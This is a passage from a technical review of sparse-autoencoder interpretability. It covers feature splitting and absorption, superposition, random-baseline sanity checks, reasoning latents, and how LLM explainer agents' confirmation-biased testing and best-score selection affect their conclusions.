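$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p).$$

The score is high only if both latents help to reconstruct the child's concept. It was high for the two children about time and much lower for the political one.

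For the "can't" latent, finding a general latent that fires on all three contractions would not be enough to show an intact hierarchy. The researcher would also need to train a probe on the tokens where the "can't" latent fires and check that the general latent's direction aligns with the probe's. The candidate from the smaller dictionary needs the same check, because a latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens would probably fire on these three contractions too.

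Comparing the two decoder directions would be misleading. When a parent and child fire together, the parent already supplies what they have in common, so the child needs to add only what is specific to it. Among pairs with perfect activation coverage, Cao and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.044 in their own SAE and 0.060 in a top-k SAE, although some of those pairs may be unrelated. An absorbing latent has to supply the shared part itself, so a strong similarity between the "can't" latent and a general latent would point towards absorption, especially if they never fired together.

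The condition about directions is not enough on its own either. For a latent that fires on "Monday", the time latent was only the third most aligned with the probe. A latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" came second, probably because "Monday" starts with "Mon". If the researcher ignored when the prefix latent fires, it would look like a better parent than the time latent.

A latent may also have more than one parent. For example, a latent for "can't" could belong under both negative contractions and words about ability. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, argue that giving each latent a single parent is too restrictive. Their method compares whole sets of possible parents. The parents must all fire on enough of the child's inputs and together match what it contributes. The child must also reduce the reconstruction error when added to them, which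 excludes a child that merely duplicates its parents. The method recovered every set of parents in a small model with a known structure, but language models have no known structure to check the results against.

### Dictionaries that reduce splitting and absorption

Repeated narrowing would be better evidence about the language model itself if dictionaries had less splitting and absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one widely used approach. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input using only its own latents. If the smallest dictionary has a latent for negative contractions but none for "can't", the general latent still has to fire on "can't" for that dictionary to reconstruct the word well. This discourages a more specific latent in a larger dictionary from replacing the general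 one on "can't".

According to *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reconstruction suffers as a result. The paper proposes a training penalty that is higher when a feature is divided between latents. Suppose a batch of text contains "can't" and "won't" once each, with an activation of 1 on both. The standard sparsity penalty adds the activations, so it is 2 whether one latent fires on both words or each word has its own. The new penalty squares each latent's activations, adds them across the batch and takes the square root, then sums the results over all latents. It is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, for one shared latent and 2 for two separate latents. To avoid merging unrelated features, the penalty applies mainly to latents with similar decoder directions.

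Jin and colleagues tested the new penalty on dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Matryoshka SAEs had the least splitting and absorption, but the penalty gave the lowest rates among the methods that preserved reconstruction. Its mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs. The penalty may also suppress real distinctions between features with similar directions, which would make a latent look broader than it should.

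Other designs make the hierarchy explicit. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes an SAE that models relations like the one between "corgi" and "dog". *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trains four linked dictionaries, from 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and assigns most latents a parent in the next smaller dictionary. The training encourages each parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's. A researcher could then look up the parent of a "can't" latent, and that parent's other children, instead of searching for them.

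On a scale where higher means less absorption, the largest of these linked dictionaries scored 0.922, against 0.844 for a separately trained SAE of the same size. The smallest scored slightly worse than its counterpart, with 0.983 against 0.988. A child feature can still fire when its parent does not, so the assigned parent is a candidate to test.

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE prevents this by allowing a child to fire only when its parent does. In GPT-2 Small, it performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and more of its parent–child pairs met both conditions, though some still failed the condition about directions. In the same comparison, SAEs based on matching pursuit, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced for learning hierarchies, did worse than ordinary top-k SAEs on splitting and absorption.

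Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, concluded that the latents of SAEs for visual data generally provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that good hierarchical structure was still hard to establish. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka training does not guarantee the same useful latents from one training run to the next. A parent for the "can't" latent could therefore appear in one dictionary and be missing from another of the same size, so the whole-dictionary check should cover several training runs.

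## Superposition, and what dictionary learning can see that a search on one unit cannot

Superposition, like splitting and absorption, cannot be detected by examining a single unit. An explainer can therefore establish that a neuron is polysemantic without determining whether its layer is in superposition. Dictionary learning, which includes SAEs, fits many directions at once and can in principle estimate how they overlap, but these estimates have serious problems.

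### Two features without superposition, and five with it

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, A and B. Each feature has a direction, which is the pair of values it gives the two neurons when fully present. If each feature had a neuron to itself, the directions would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) for A and (−0.71, 0.71) for B.

An explainer that studies the second neuron measures 0.71 on texts with A and 0.71 on texts with B. It would accept both hypotheses, reject any others, and correctly call the neuron polysemantic. But the layer has only as many features as dimensions, and the two directions are still at right angles, so nothing is in superposition. Rotating the directions back would separate the features perfectly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to explain why they define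 superposition by feature directions rather than neuron responses.

Now suppose the same two neurons represent five features, with directions 72° apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. The first neuron is aligned with feature A.

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

An explainer usually sees activations after a ReLU, so it would find that the first neuron fires at 1 on A, at 0.31 on B and E, and not at all on C and D. If it counted only activations of at least half the strongest known one, as Han and colleagues did when they scored SAGE's descriptions, it would accept A, reject the other four and describe the neuron as monosemantic, although the layer is in superposition. InterpAgent might reach a different conclusion if its controls contained C or D, because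 a steady 0.31 on texts with B would be easy to distinguish from zero.

The weak activations are hard to interpret even for a careful explainer. A reading of 0.31 may mean that B is fully present or that A is present at about a third of its full strength. A text with both B and E gives 0.62, which passes the half-strength standard although A is absent, so the explainer might record it as a second meaning. A text with both A and C gives only 0.19 although A is fully present, and the explainer might record it as an exception.

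A threshold would remove the weak activations and the evidence they provide. A latent that reads out A and subtracts 0.31 fires at 0.69 on A and does not fire on any of the other features alone. Tests with one feature at a time would therefore show the latent responding only to A.

### Why one neuron is not enough

Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The overlaps between all pairs of features are the entries of $W^\top W$. If $R$ is any rotation, then

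$$(RW)^\top (RW) = W^\top R^\top R\, W = W^\top W,$$

so rotating the features changes how every neuron responds but leaves every overlap the same. Elhage and colleagues define superposition in terms of this matrix. A representation is in superposition if $W^\top W$ has no inverse, which is always the case when there are more features than dimensions.

One neuron gives only one row of $W$. In the rotated example, the second neuron's response is 0.71 to both A and B, and it would be the same if A and B overlapped completely, both with the direction (0.71, 0.71).

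A single row can sometimes show that directions overlap. If all the directions have length one and are at right angles, the squares of a neuron's responses add up to at most 1. They add up to 1 for the rotated neuron and 2.5 for the first neuron of the pentagon. But an explainer could use this test only if it knew the length of each direction, which depends on the whole layer, and knew that the features it had found were separate.

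The kind of unit also matters. Elhage and colleagues point out that in some parts of a network, such as the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, nothing encourages features to line up with individual dimensions, so polysemantic dimensions are normal there even without superposition. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

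### Why a network would overlap its features

The pentagon comes from an experiment by Elhage and colleagues. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into fewer numbers and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance, and it stored more of them when each was present less often. When features were usually present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

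Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case. Two features, each present with probability $p$, share one dimension as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU recovers the first from positive values and the second from negative ones. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. The expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an error of $p$. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.05$, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

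This case also limits what a linear probe can show. The best linear readout of $h$ explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU explains about 95% when each feature is active 5% of the time. A linear probe may therefore get a mediocre score on a feature that the network can recover almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. Their experiments do not show how much of the polysemanticity in a language model comes from superposition.

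### Polysemanticity by accident

Neurons can also become polysemantic when there are more than enough of them to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, trace this to the random initial weights. Some neuron will happen to respond slightly more to dogs than the others do, and training strengthens that response. If the same neuron also happens to respond most to aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

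With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two given features start on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about 5 pairs of features are expected to collide on the same neuron. In the toy model that Lecomte and colleagues trained, roughly half of the collisions last, because two features can share a neuron if one makes its value positive and the other makes it negative. That leaves two or three polysemantic neurons, even though the layer has ten times as many neurons as features. To make collisions unlikely, the number of neurons has to grow with the square of the number of features.

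An explainer that looks only for high activations would miss half of what such a neuron represents, since aeroplanes push its value below zero. By a simple count, the pair is not in superposition, because the layer has fewer features than dimensions. But it meets the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, which requires only that a set of features overlap and that one decoder can recover them all.

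The toy model makes accidental polysemanticity easy to produce because it never shows two features together and it penalises activations to push each feature onto a single neuron. A commenter on the original post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely do, but agreed that someone should test it. In a later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, they found that noise in the neurons can also cause accidental polysemanticity. They leave open how common it is in real networks, and whether anyone could recognise it in a trained network without knowing how training went.

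### What a dictionary adds

If features are rare, most inputs in the pentagon layer contain at most one, so the pairs of neuron values lie mostly along five rays from the origin. A single neuron's value gives only a point's position along that neuron's axis, where the rays for B and E look the same. An SAE trained on both values can place a latent along each ray. In the rotated example, it would find two perpendicular rays.

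With the directions in hand, a researcher can measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a feature's capacity. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it is

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. Each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 0.4, and the five together use up both dimensions. In the rotated example, each feature has a capacity of 1.

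| | Search path for one unit | Dictionary learning on one layer |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The unit's activation on texts the explainer chose | How well a sparse sum of directions rebuilds the layer's activations |
| Scope | One unit at a time | All directions together, though rare features may be missing |
| Main cost | Calls to a language model for each unit | One large training run, before anyone explains a latent |
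| Dependence on language | Every hypothesis has to be a phrase | None in training, but labels need words |
| Causal tests | Part of the search in DAFI and HyVE | None in training, but each latent gives a direction to change |

Training a dictionary and explaining its latents are closer in cost than they may seem. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B in about 12 hours each on a single GPU. At InterpAgent's price of about $6 per thousand latents, explaining every latent in one of these dictionaries would cost about $440. Large collections of dictionaries take far more computing power. Google's Gemma Scope suite, which covers many layers and sizes, used over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, according to Shi and colleagues.

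An explainer's reliance on language matters most when a feature has no obvious name. If the explainer cannot put the pattern into words, it will reject every hypothesis it tries, whereas a dictionary can contain a direction that nobody knows how to describe. Ambiguous words can also make a unit look more polysemantic than it is. An explainer might count prison cells and blood cells as two meanings when the neuron responds to the word "cell". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested neurons on words with several senses. Among the neurons that standard scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form. The percentage is probably lower in ordinary text, which contains fewer ambiguous words. SAE latents have the same problem, since 18% to 36% of them did not separate different senses of a word.

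Neither dictionary learning nor a search on one unit automatically provides causal evidence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the information being present in the activations to a full account of the computation. The third level is recovering a feature's direction, which SAE training is meant to do. SAGE's input tests do not reach that level because they only measure one unit's activations. The fifth level is testing whether changing the feature changes the model's behaviour, and an explainer that intervenes can provide evidence for it.

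### Random baselines that score nearly as well

The best reason for caution about dictionaries comes from experiments where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. Top-k SAEs found 99.9% of the directions, so it was possible to recover them.

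In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k SAEs recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary can therefore give a good reconstruction but a badly wrong list of features. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike real ones, but top-k SAEs also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features.

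The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. One had its decoder directions frozen at random values, and another had its encoder frozen the same way. The third, called soft-frozen, had to keep each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the best single latent identifies a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

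| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, a version of the detection score, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. This seems right, and it applies to explainers, since a latent with a good description may come from a dictionary whose directions are mostly wrong.

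Each random baseline falls short of the trained SAE on at least one measure, so these results don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random. The closest baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, is also not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal, and its encoder trains freely. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68. That is harder to explain by the decoder's freedom to learn, although even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31 to a perpendicular feature.

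The frozen decoder has a related weakness as a control, because a latent's activations depend on the encoder, which still learns when the decoder is frozen. In the version with random activation patterns, the encoder is frozen, and only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

Some of the metrics also have little room to show a difference. For Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Across all their comparisons, Korznikov and colleagues found trained SAEs significantly better on variance explained in 30 of 30 cases, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. They describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not "a verdict against SAEs".

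### Evidence that SAEs learn something real

Games make a better test than ordinary text because the rules define what a model needs to know. Shi and colleagues describe a study that measured how well SAE latents from a language model trained on chess moves could reconstruct the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, while dictionaries trained on an untrained copy of the network scored 0.01, so the latents must depend on something the model learned. Linear probes trained on the correct answers scored 0.98, which means the dictionaries missed some of what the model had learned. Shi and colleagues add that frozen dictionaries are worse than trained ones at controlling a specific behaviour by changing only a few latents.

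In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared SAE latents with the model's own neurons. They measured how much each unit's activations differed between categories, such as the 14 topics in DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries. A score of 0 means the unit's activations are distributed identically in every category, and 1 means the distributions do not overlap. For Gemma 2 2B, the average score on DBpedia was 0.41 for neurons, 0.62 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.68 for one with about 65,000. SAEs also scored higher than neurons on the other four datasets.

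The gain was useful in practice when Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from the model while leaving others intact. Their own method weakens an activation more when it is typical of the target concept, and with this method latents gave better results than neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched units off entirely, latents did better in only 19 of 40, so the advantage depends on using the strength of the activation.

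A unit can have a high separability score without being monosemantic. For example, a unit that fires weakly on sport and strongly on business would score well while responding to two unrelated subjects. The score also favours latents that rarely fire, because a unit that fires for only one category automatically gets a 1. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the larger SAE did much worse than the smaller one on a set of film reviews, at 0.22 against 0.39. Adding a frozen dictionary to this comparison would be useful, since its latents are sparse too.

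### Counts that depend on size and seed

A dictionary's size is a poor estimate of how many features a layer has, because the researcher chooses that size. Korznikov and colleagues gave their dictionaries 32 latents for every dimension of the layer. When a dictionary has more latents than the layer has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, even if they are random, so overlap alone is not evidence of superposition.

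Counting only the latents that fire does not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues review a comparison on a small language model in which the number of active transcoder latents rose with the size of the dictionary. A newer method, which breaks the model's weights rather than its activations into simple parts, used roughly 6,500 to 7,000 parts whether it had half or four times as many available as in the main experiment. Its developers attribute this stability to reduced splitting. A count that levels off is better evidence about the model, though the parts are pieces of computation and need not correspond one to one with features.

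The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, whose title is its main finding. Measurements by Korznikov and colleagues suggest one reason. After 5% of training, an SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. If many directions stay near where they began, a different seed will lead to different latents.

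Even a dictionary of the right size may mix several features in one latent. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which these polysemantic latents arise because features often occur together. Two common features can often occur together by chance, even if the presence of one doesn't make the other more likely. The pressure to use few latents then favors giving the combination its own latent.

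### Latents for reasoning that follow surface cues

The latents in a dictionary are unlabelled, and the usual shortcut for finding an interesting one is to compare activations on two kinds of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that this shortcut identifies as representing reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words or phrases that activate each latent most strongly.

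Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the latents became more active, including those with only small effects. In the main experiments, 23–66% showed a large effect. Many of the latents may therefore detect words such as "wait" that are common in written reasoning.

Ma and colleagues put 248 of the remaining latents through a search much like an explainer's. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each latent responded to, then wrote ordinary text that should activate it and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds and could stop early after finding three examples of each kind. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

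The test was strict enough that even a latent with a well-understood meaning might fail it, since a language model had ten rounds to find exceptions. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which a test of single latents would miss, and they give a mathematical reason to expect this. In their simplified model, reasoning text contains one stable cue plus variation spread over many dimensions. A sparsity penalty keeps the cue but suppresses the variation, because each small part of the variation adds more to the penalty than it improves the reconstruction. This happens even if the dictionary has exactly the right directions, so better training would not necessarily fix it.

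### When the two methods agree or disagree

Neither dictionary learning nor an automated explainer provides ground truth, so their agreement is stronger evidence when they could have disagreed. An explainer that studies a latent takes its unit from the dictionary, so it cannot confirm that the dictionary divided the layer correctly. The two can also agree because they share a mistake. For example, before the further tests, an explainer that read the top examples of a supposed reasoning latent would probably have called it a reasoning latent too.

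For a more independent comparison, a researcher could run an explainer on a neuron, then train an SAE on its layer without using the explainer's results. Each latent's decoder direction includes a weight for that neuron. Multiplying this weight by the latent's activation gives the latent's contribution to the neuron. In the rotated example, a perfect dictionary would have two latents with weights of 0.71. In the pentagon, it would have five, with weights of 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The researcher could also check whether a weak activation, such as 0.31, came from the latent for B or from a weakly active latent for A.

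If the explainer accepts two meanings for a neuron and the dictionary has a latent for each, the neuron is probably polysemantic. The evidence is stronger if the same two latents appear in dictionaries trained with other seeds and sizes. But this is little evidence for or against superposition, which depends on whether the layer has more stable directions than dimensions.

If the explainer finds two meanings but one latent covers both, the explainer may have divided a single broad feature, or the SAE may have merged two features that often occur together. Testing texts that contain only one of the two meanings, or training a larger dictionary, would help to decide which happened. If the explainer finds one meaning but several latents contribute to the neuron, the SAE may have split a feature, or the explainer may have missed meanings that activate the neuron weakly or push it below zero.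 The researcher can test this by running texts that activate each latent and measuring the neuron's value before the ReLU.

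## How the searcher's habits shape the path

Two explainers can study the same model and leave different search paths. Tan and colleagues gave ten agents the same 20 concepts to look for in the same dictionaries. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 test texts per search and measured 20 candidate latents directly, while Claude Opus 5 wrote 78 texts and measured 80 candidates. After it began measuring candidates, Gemini 3.8 Flash went back to look for new ones in 88% of its searches, while GLM-5.2 did so in 13%.

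The model under study was the same throughout, so these differences must come from the agents or the software that ran them. Longer searches were not necessarily better. Kimi K3 had the highest overall score with only 39 texts per search. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the experts' reference latent about equally often, although Opus repeatedly wrote new texts to test it and Sonnet tended to rely on the initial ranking. Finding a latent for a concept, as these agents did, is the reverse of an explainer's task, but both require deciding what to test and when to stop.

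### A preference for tests that confirm

Researchers have measured one habit in detail, the preference for positive tests, which cannot expose a hypothesis that is too narrow. Jhaveri and colleagues studied it with a larger version of Wason's number game, in which a language model has 45 rounds to find the hidden rule. In each round it states its current guess, proposes a new triple and learns whether the triple obeys the rule. The starting triple always fits four different rules, so it cannot identify the hidden one by itself. For example, −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, have mixed signs, include a multiple of three and have the largest number in the middle.

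Jhaveri and colleagues had a language model translate each guess into a short program, and they counted a test as positive if the program accepted the next triple. They ran 80 games for each of eleven configurations of eight models. The ratios they report imply that 58–88% of the tests were positive, and the models found the rule in 6–73% of games.

They also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. Under "Think-in-Opposites", the model must pick a property of its previous triple and propose a triple that is opposite in that respect. Under "Dual-Goal", it must find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit the hidden rule and one for those that don't. The table gives results for the six configurations that reason at length before answering.

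| Model | Positive tests | Rule found | Positive tests, Think-in-Opposites | Rule found, Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87% | 21% | 74% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84% | 34% | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 41% | 65% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76% | 35% | 68% | 46% |
| QwQ-32B | 74% | 50% | 73% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 73% | 57% | 78% |

Averaged over both prompts, the success rate of these models rose from 42% to 56%. The average for the five configurations without extended reasoning rose from 19% to 25% with Think-in-Opposites but fell to 13% with Dual-Goal.

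Configurations that ran more negative tests tended to succeed more often. This correlation is weak evidence that negative tests help, because a model stuck on a wrong guess may keep confirming it until the game ends. The prompts provide better evidence, since they changed the model's behaviour and its success rate then rose. However, QwQ-32B improved by nine percentage points with almost no change in its share of positive tests, so the prompt must also help in other ways.

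Training can reduce the habit too. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests that it had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Even without the prompt, the fine-tuned model did better than the original, including in a different game about which objects switch on a machine. It also got better at correcting its own mathematics. With five retries, it solved 60% of the problems in a competition set, while the original solved 33%.

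*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses categories of things instead of numbers. The player, a language model, sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and has to identify a hidden category, in this case animals. The items always come from a narrower category, here vertebrates, so the natural first guess is too narrow. On each of up to 20 turns, the player either tests three more items or guesses the category. It states its current hypothesis before each test, and a second copy of the same model answers whether the items fit.

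Twelve models played 100 games each. Among those without extended reasoning, 66–82% of tests were positive, and the best of them found the category in 41% of games. GPT-5.2-Chat, a reasoning model, made positive tests 27% of the time and found the category in 75% of games. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared individual games while allowing for differences between models. They estimated that the odds of success in a game with 75% positive tests were about an eighth of those in a game with 25%. Wrong answers from the second copy had no clear effect. The researchers did not test any way to reduce the habit.

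Their games favour negative tests by design, because the hidden category is always broader than the one the examples came from. One-shot labels for latents are often too broad, so positive tests can be the useful ones there.

Players in these games also sometimes guessed that the items shared a first letter or a number of vowels, and at least one such guess appeared in 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost. This habit may help an explainer, because some latents respond to spelling. Parkhamchuk and Payne found one that fires on tokens ending in "u". A one-shot explainer had described it as "short substrings". Although an agent that never considered spelling would do well in the category game, it would do badly on this latent.

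### How the habit hides a second meaning

Neither study tested explainers on neurons or latents, so what follows is an inference. An explainer usually begins in the same position as a player in the category game. The neuron discussed earlier responds to both Korean text and academic citations. If its strongest examples are all Korean, the explainer's first hypothesis is "Korean text", and only a text outside that hypothesis can reveal that the neuron also responds to citations.

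How likely is the explainer to find them? Let $T$ be the number of tests, $s$ the share that are positive, and $q$ the probability that a negative test happens to contain the second meaning. If the tests are independent, the explainer misses the second meaning with probability

$$(1-q)^{(1-s)T}.$$

The table gives this probability for 20 tests. The values of $q$ are illustrative.

| Share of positive tests | Negative tests | $q$ = 50% | $q$ = 5% | $q$ = 0.1% |
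|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 6% | 81% | 99.6% |
| 25% | 15 | Under 0.01% | 46% | 98.5% |

The chance of a hit might be 50% in the category game, where a player who suspects vertebrates and tries insects is already testing the rest of the hidden category. An unrelated second meaning is much harder to hit. A 5% chance would require varied tests from many kinds of text, and 0.1% is more realistic for near misses such as Japanese or Chinese sentences.

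The habit therefore does far more damage with a polysemantic neuron than in the games used to measure it. Running more negative tests helps only if they are varied. InterpAgent already makes half of its prompts controls, but it matches them to the hypothesis, which keeps $q$ small. Think-in-Opposites has a similar limitation. It might lead an explainer from formal Korean to casual Korean, and then to casual English, but there is no particular reason it would reach a list of references. It would probably help more when a hypothesis is slightly too narrow than when the neuron has an unrelated second meaning.

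An explainer that prefers positive tests would produce a short path for a polysemantic neuron, with one hypothesis and a series of confirmations, like the path for a monosemantic neuron. A reader who judged neurons by their paths would therefore undercount the polysemantic ones, and the error would be largest for the explainers that most prefer positive tests. GPT-5-Nano, the kind of small, inexpensive model that is attractive for labelling latents in bulk, won only 12% of the category games, the fewest of any model.

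### InterpAgent's win rates

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that revising a hypothesis improves it, even though an explainer's habits can mislead the explainer. For each latent, their agent ranked five candidates on its seven metrics: a one-shot label and the hypotheses from four rounds of revision. The same language model wrote all five. The table shows how often each candidate came first.

| Explainer | Layer | Latents | One-shot label | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
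|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

The agent ranked five candidates for each latent, one label and four revisions, so a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. A revision came first for 83% of latents with Claude and about 79% with Gemini, both close to that rate.

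With 60 latents, random ranking would typically put the label's share within about five percentage points of 20%, so Claude's 16.7% is consistent with chance. In all three rows for Claude and Gemini, the results do not differ significantly from an even split between the five candidates on a standard chi-squared test. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also write that the improvement tends to appear in the first one or two revisions. Random ranking would give those two revisions 40% of the wins, and they had 38% with Claude and 42–45% with Gemini.

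GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. The initial label won 34–39% of the time, and in layer 13, with 1,500 latents, chance could not plausibly explain a figure so far above 20%. The first revision won only 6–9% of the time. By these metrics, GPT-4o mini's first attempt to improve a label usually made it worse, and later revisions only partly recovered.

Revision could still be useful despite these win rates. They count only first places, so a revision that was much better than the label would count the same as one that barely beat it. The 20% baseline also assumes that the five candidates are equally distinct. If the four revisions were paraphrases that always received the same scores, they would count as one candidate, and an equally good label would win half the time. A label that won only 17–21% of the time would then be worse than the revisions. The right baseline is between 20% and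 50%, depending on how similar the revisions are.

The agent writes a new set of prompts for each hypothesis, so the hypotheses are not tested on the same texts. A revision may score higher because its prompts are easier.

The safest conclusion is that a win by the label is poor evidence that the latent is polysemantic or poorly defined. When the label wins about a fifth of the time, as it does with Claude and Gemini, random ranking could produce all of those wins.

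The evaluation of SAGE did not have this problem, because it compared one final description of each latent with one label and used the size of the scores instead of counting first places. It also measured predictive accuracy on texts held out from the search, where SAGE made a modest gain. That gain is therefore better evidence that iteration can help, though SAGE is a different agent and ran on a stronger model, GPT-5.

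### Why the best score is too high

An explainer that tries several hypotheses and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to overestimate how good it is. Suppose an agent tries five hypotheses, each of which correctly predicts the unit's response on 75% of possible tests, and scores each one on 24 tests. The number of correct predictions varies by luck, and the winner is usually a hypothesis that was lucky. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one hypothesis gets at most $x$ predictions right, the expected best score is

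$$\frac{1}{24}\sum_{x=0}^{23}\big(1 - F(x)^5\big) \approx 0.85.$$

The agent would appear to have improved from 0.75 to 0.85, even though every hypothesis was equally good. On 24 new tests, the winning hypothesis would score 0.75 on average.

This calculation assumes that all five hypotheses have the same true accuracy, that each has its own tests, that every result is independent, and that the agent reports the score it used to choose the winner. The inflation would usually be smaller if all the hypotheses faced the same tests, because their luck would be partly shared. It would be larger if the tests within each hypothesis's set resembled each other. For example, if each set of 24 prompts amounted to only six independent tests, the expected best score would be about 0.93. Compared with the original calculation, using 240 independent tests per hypothesis would lower the expected best score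 to 0.78, and trying ten hypotheses with 24 tests each would raise it to 0.88.

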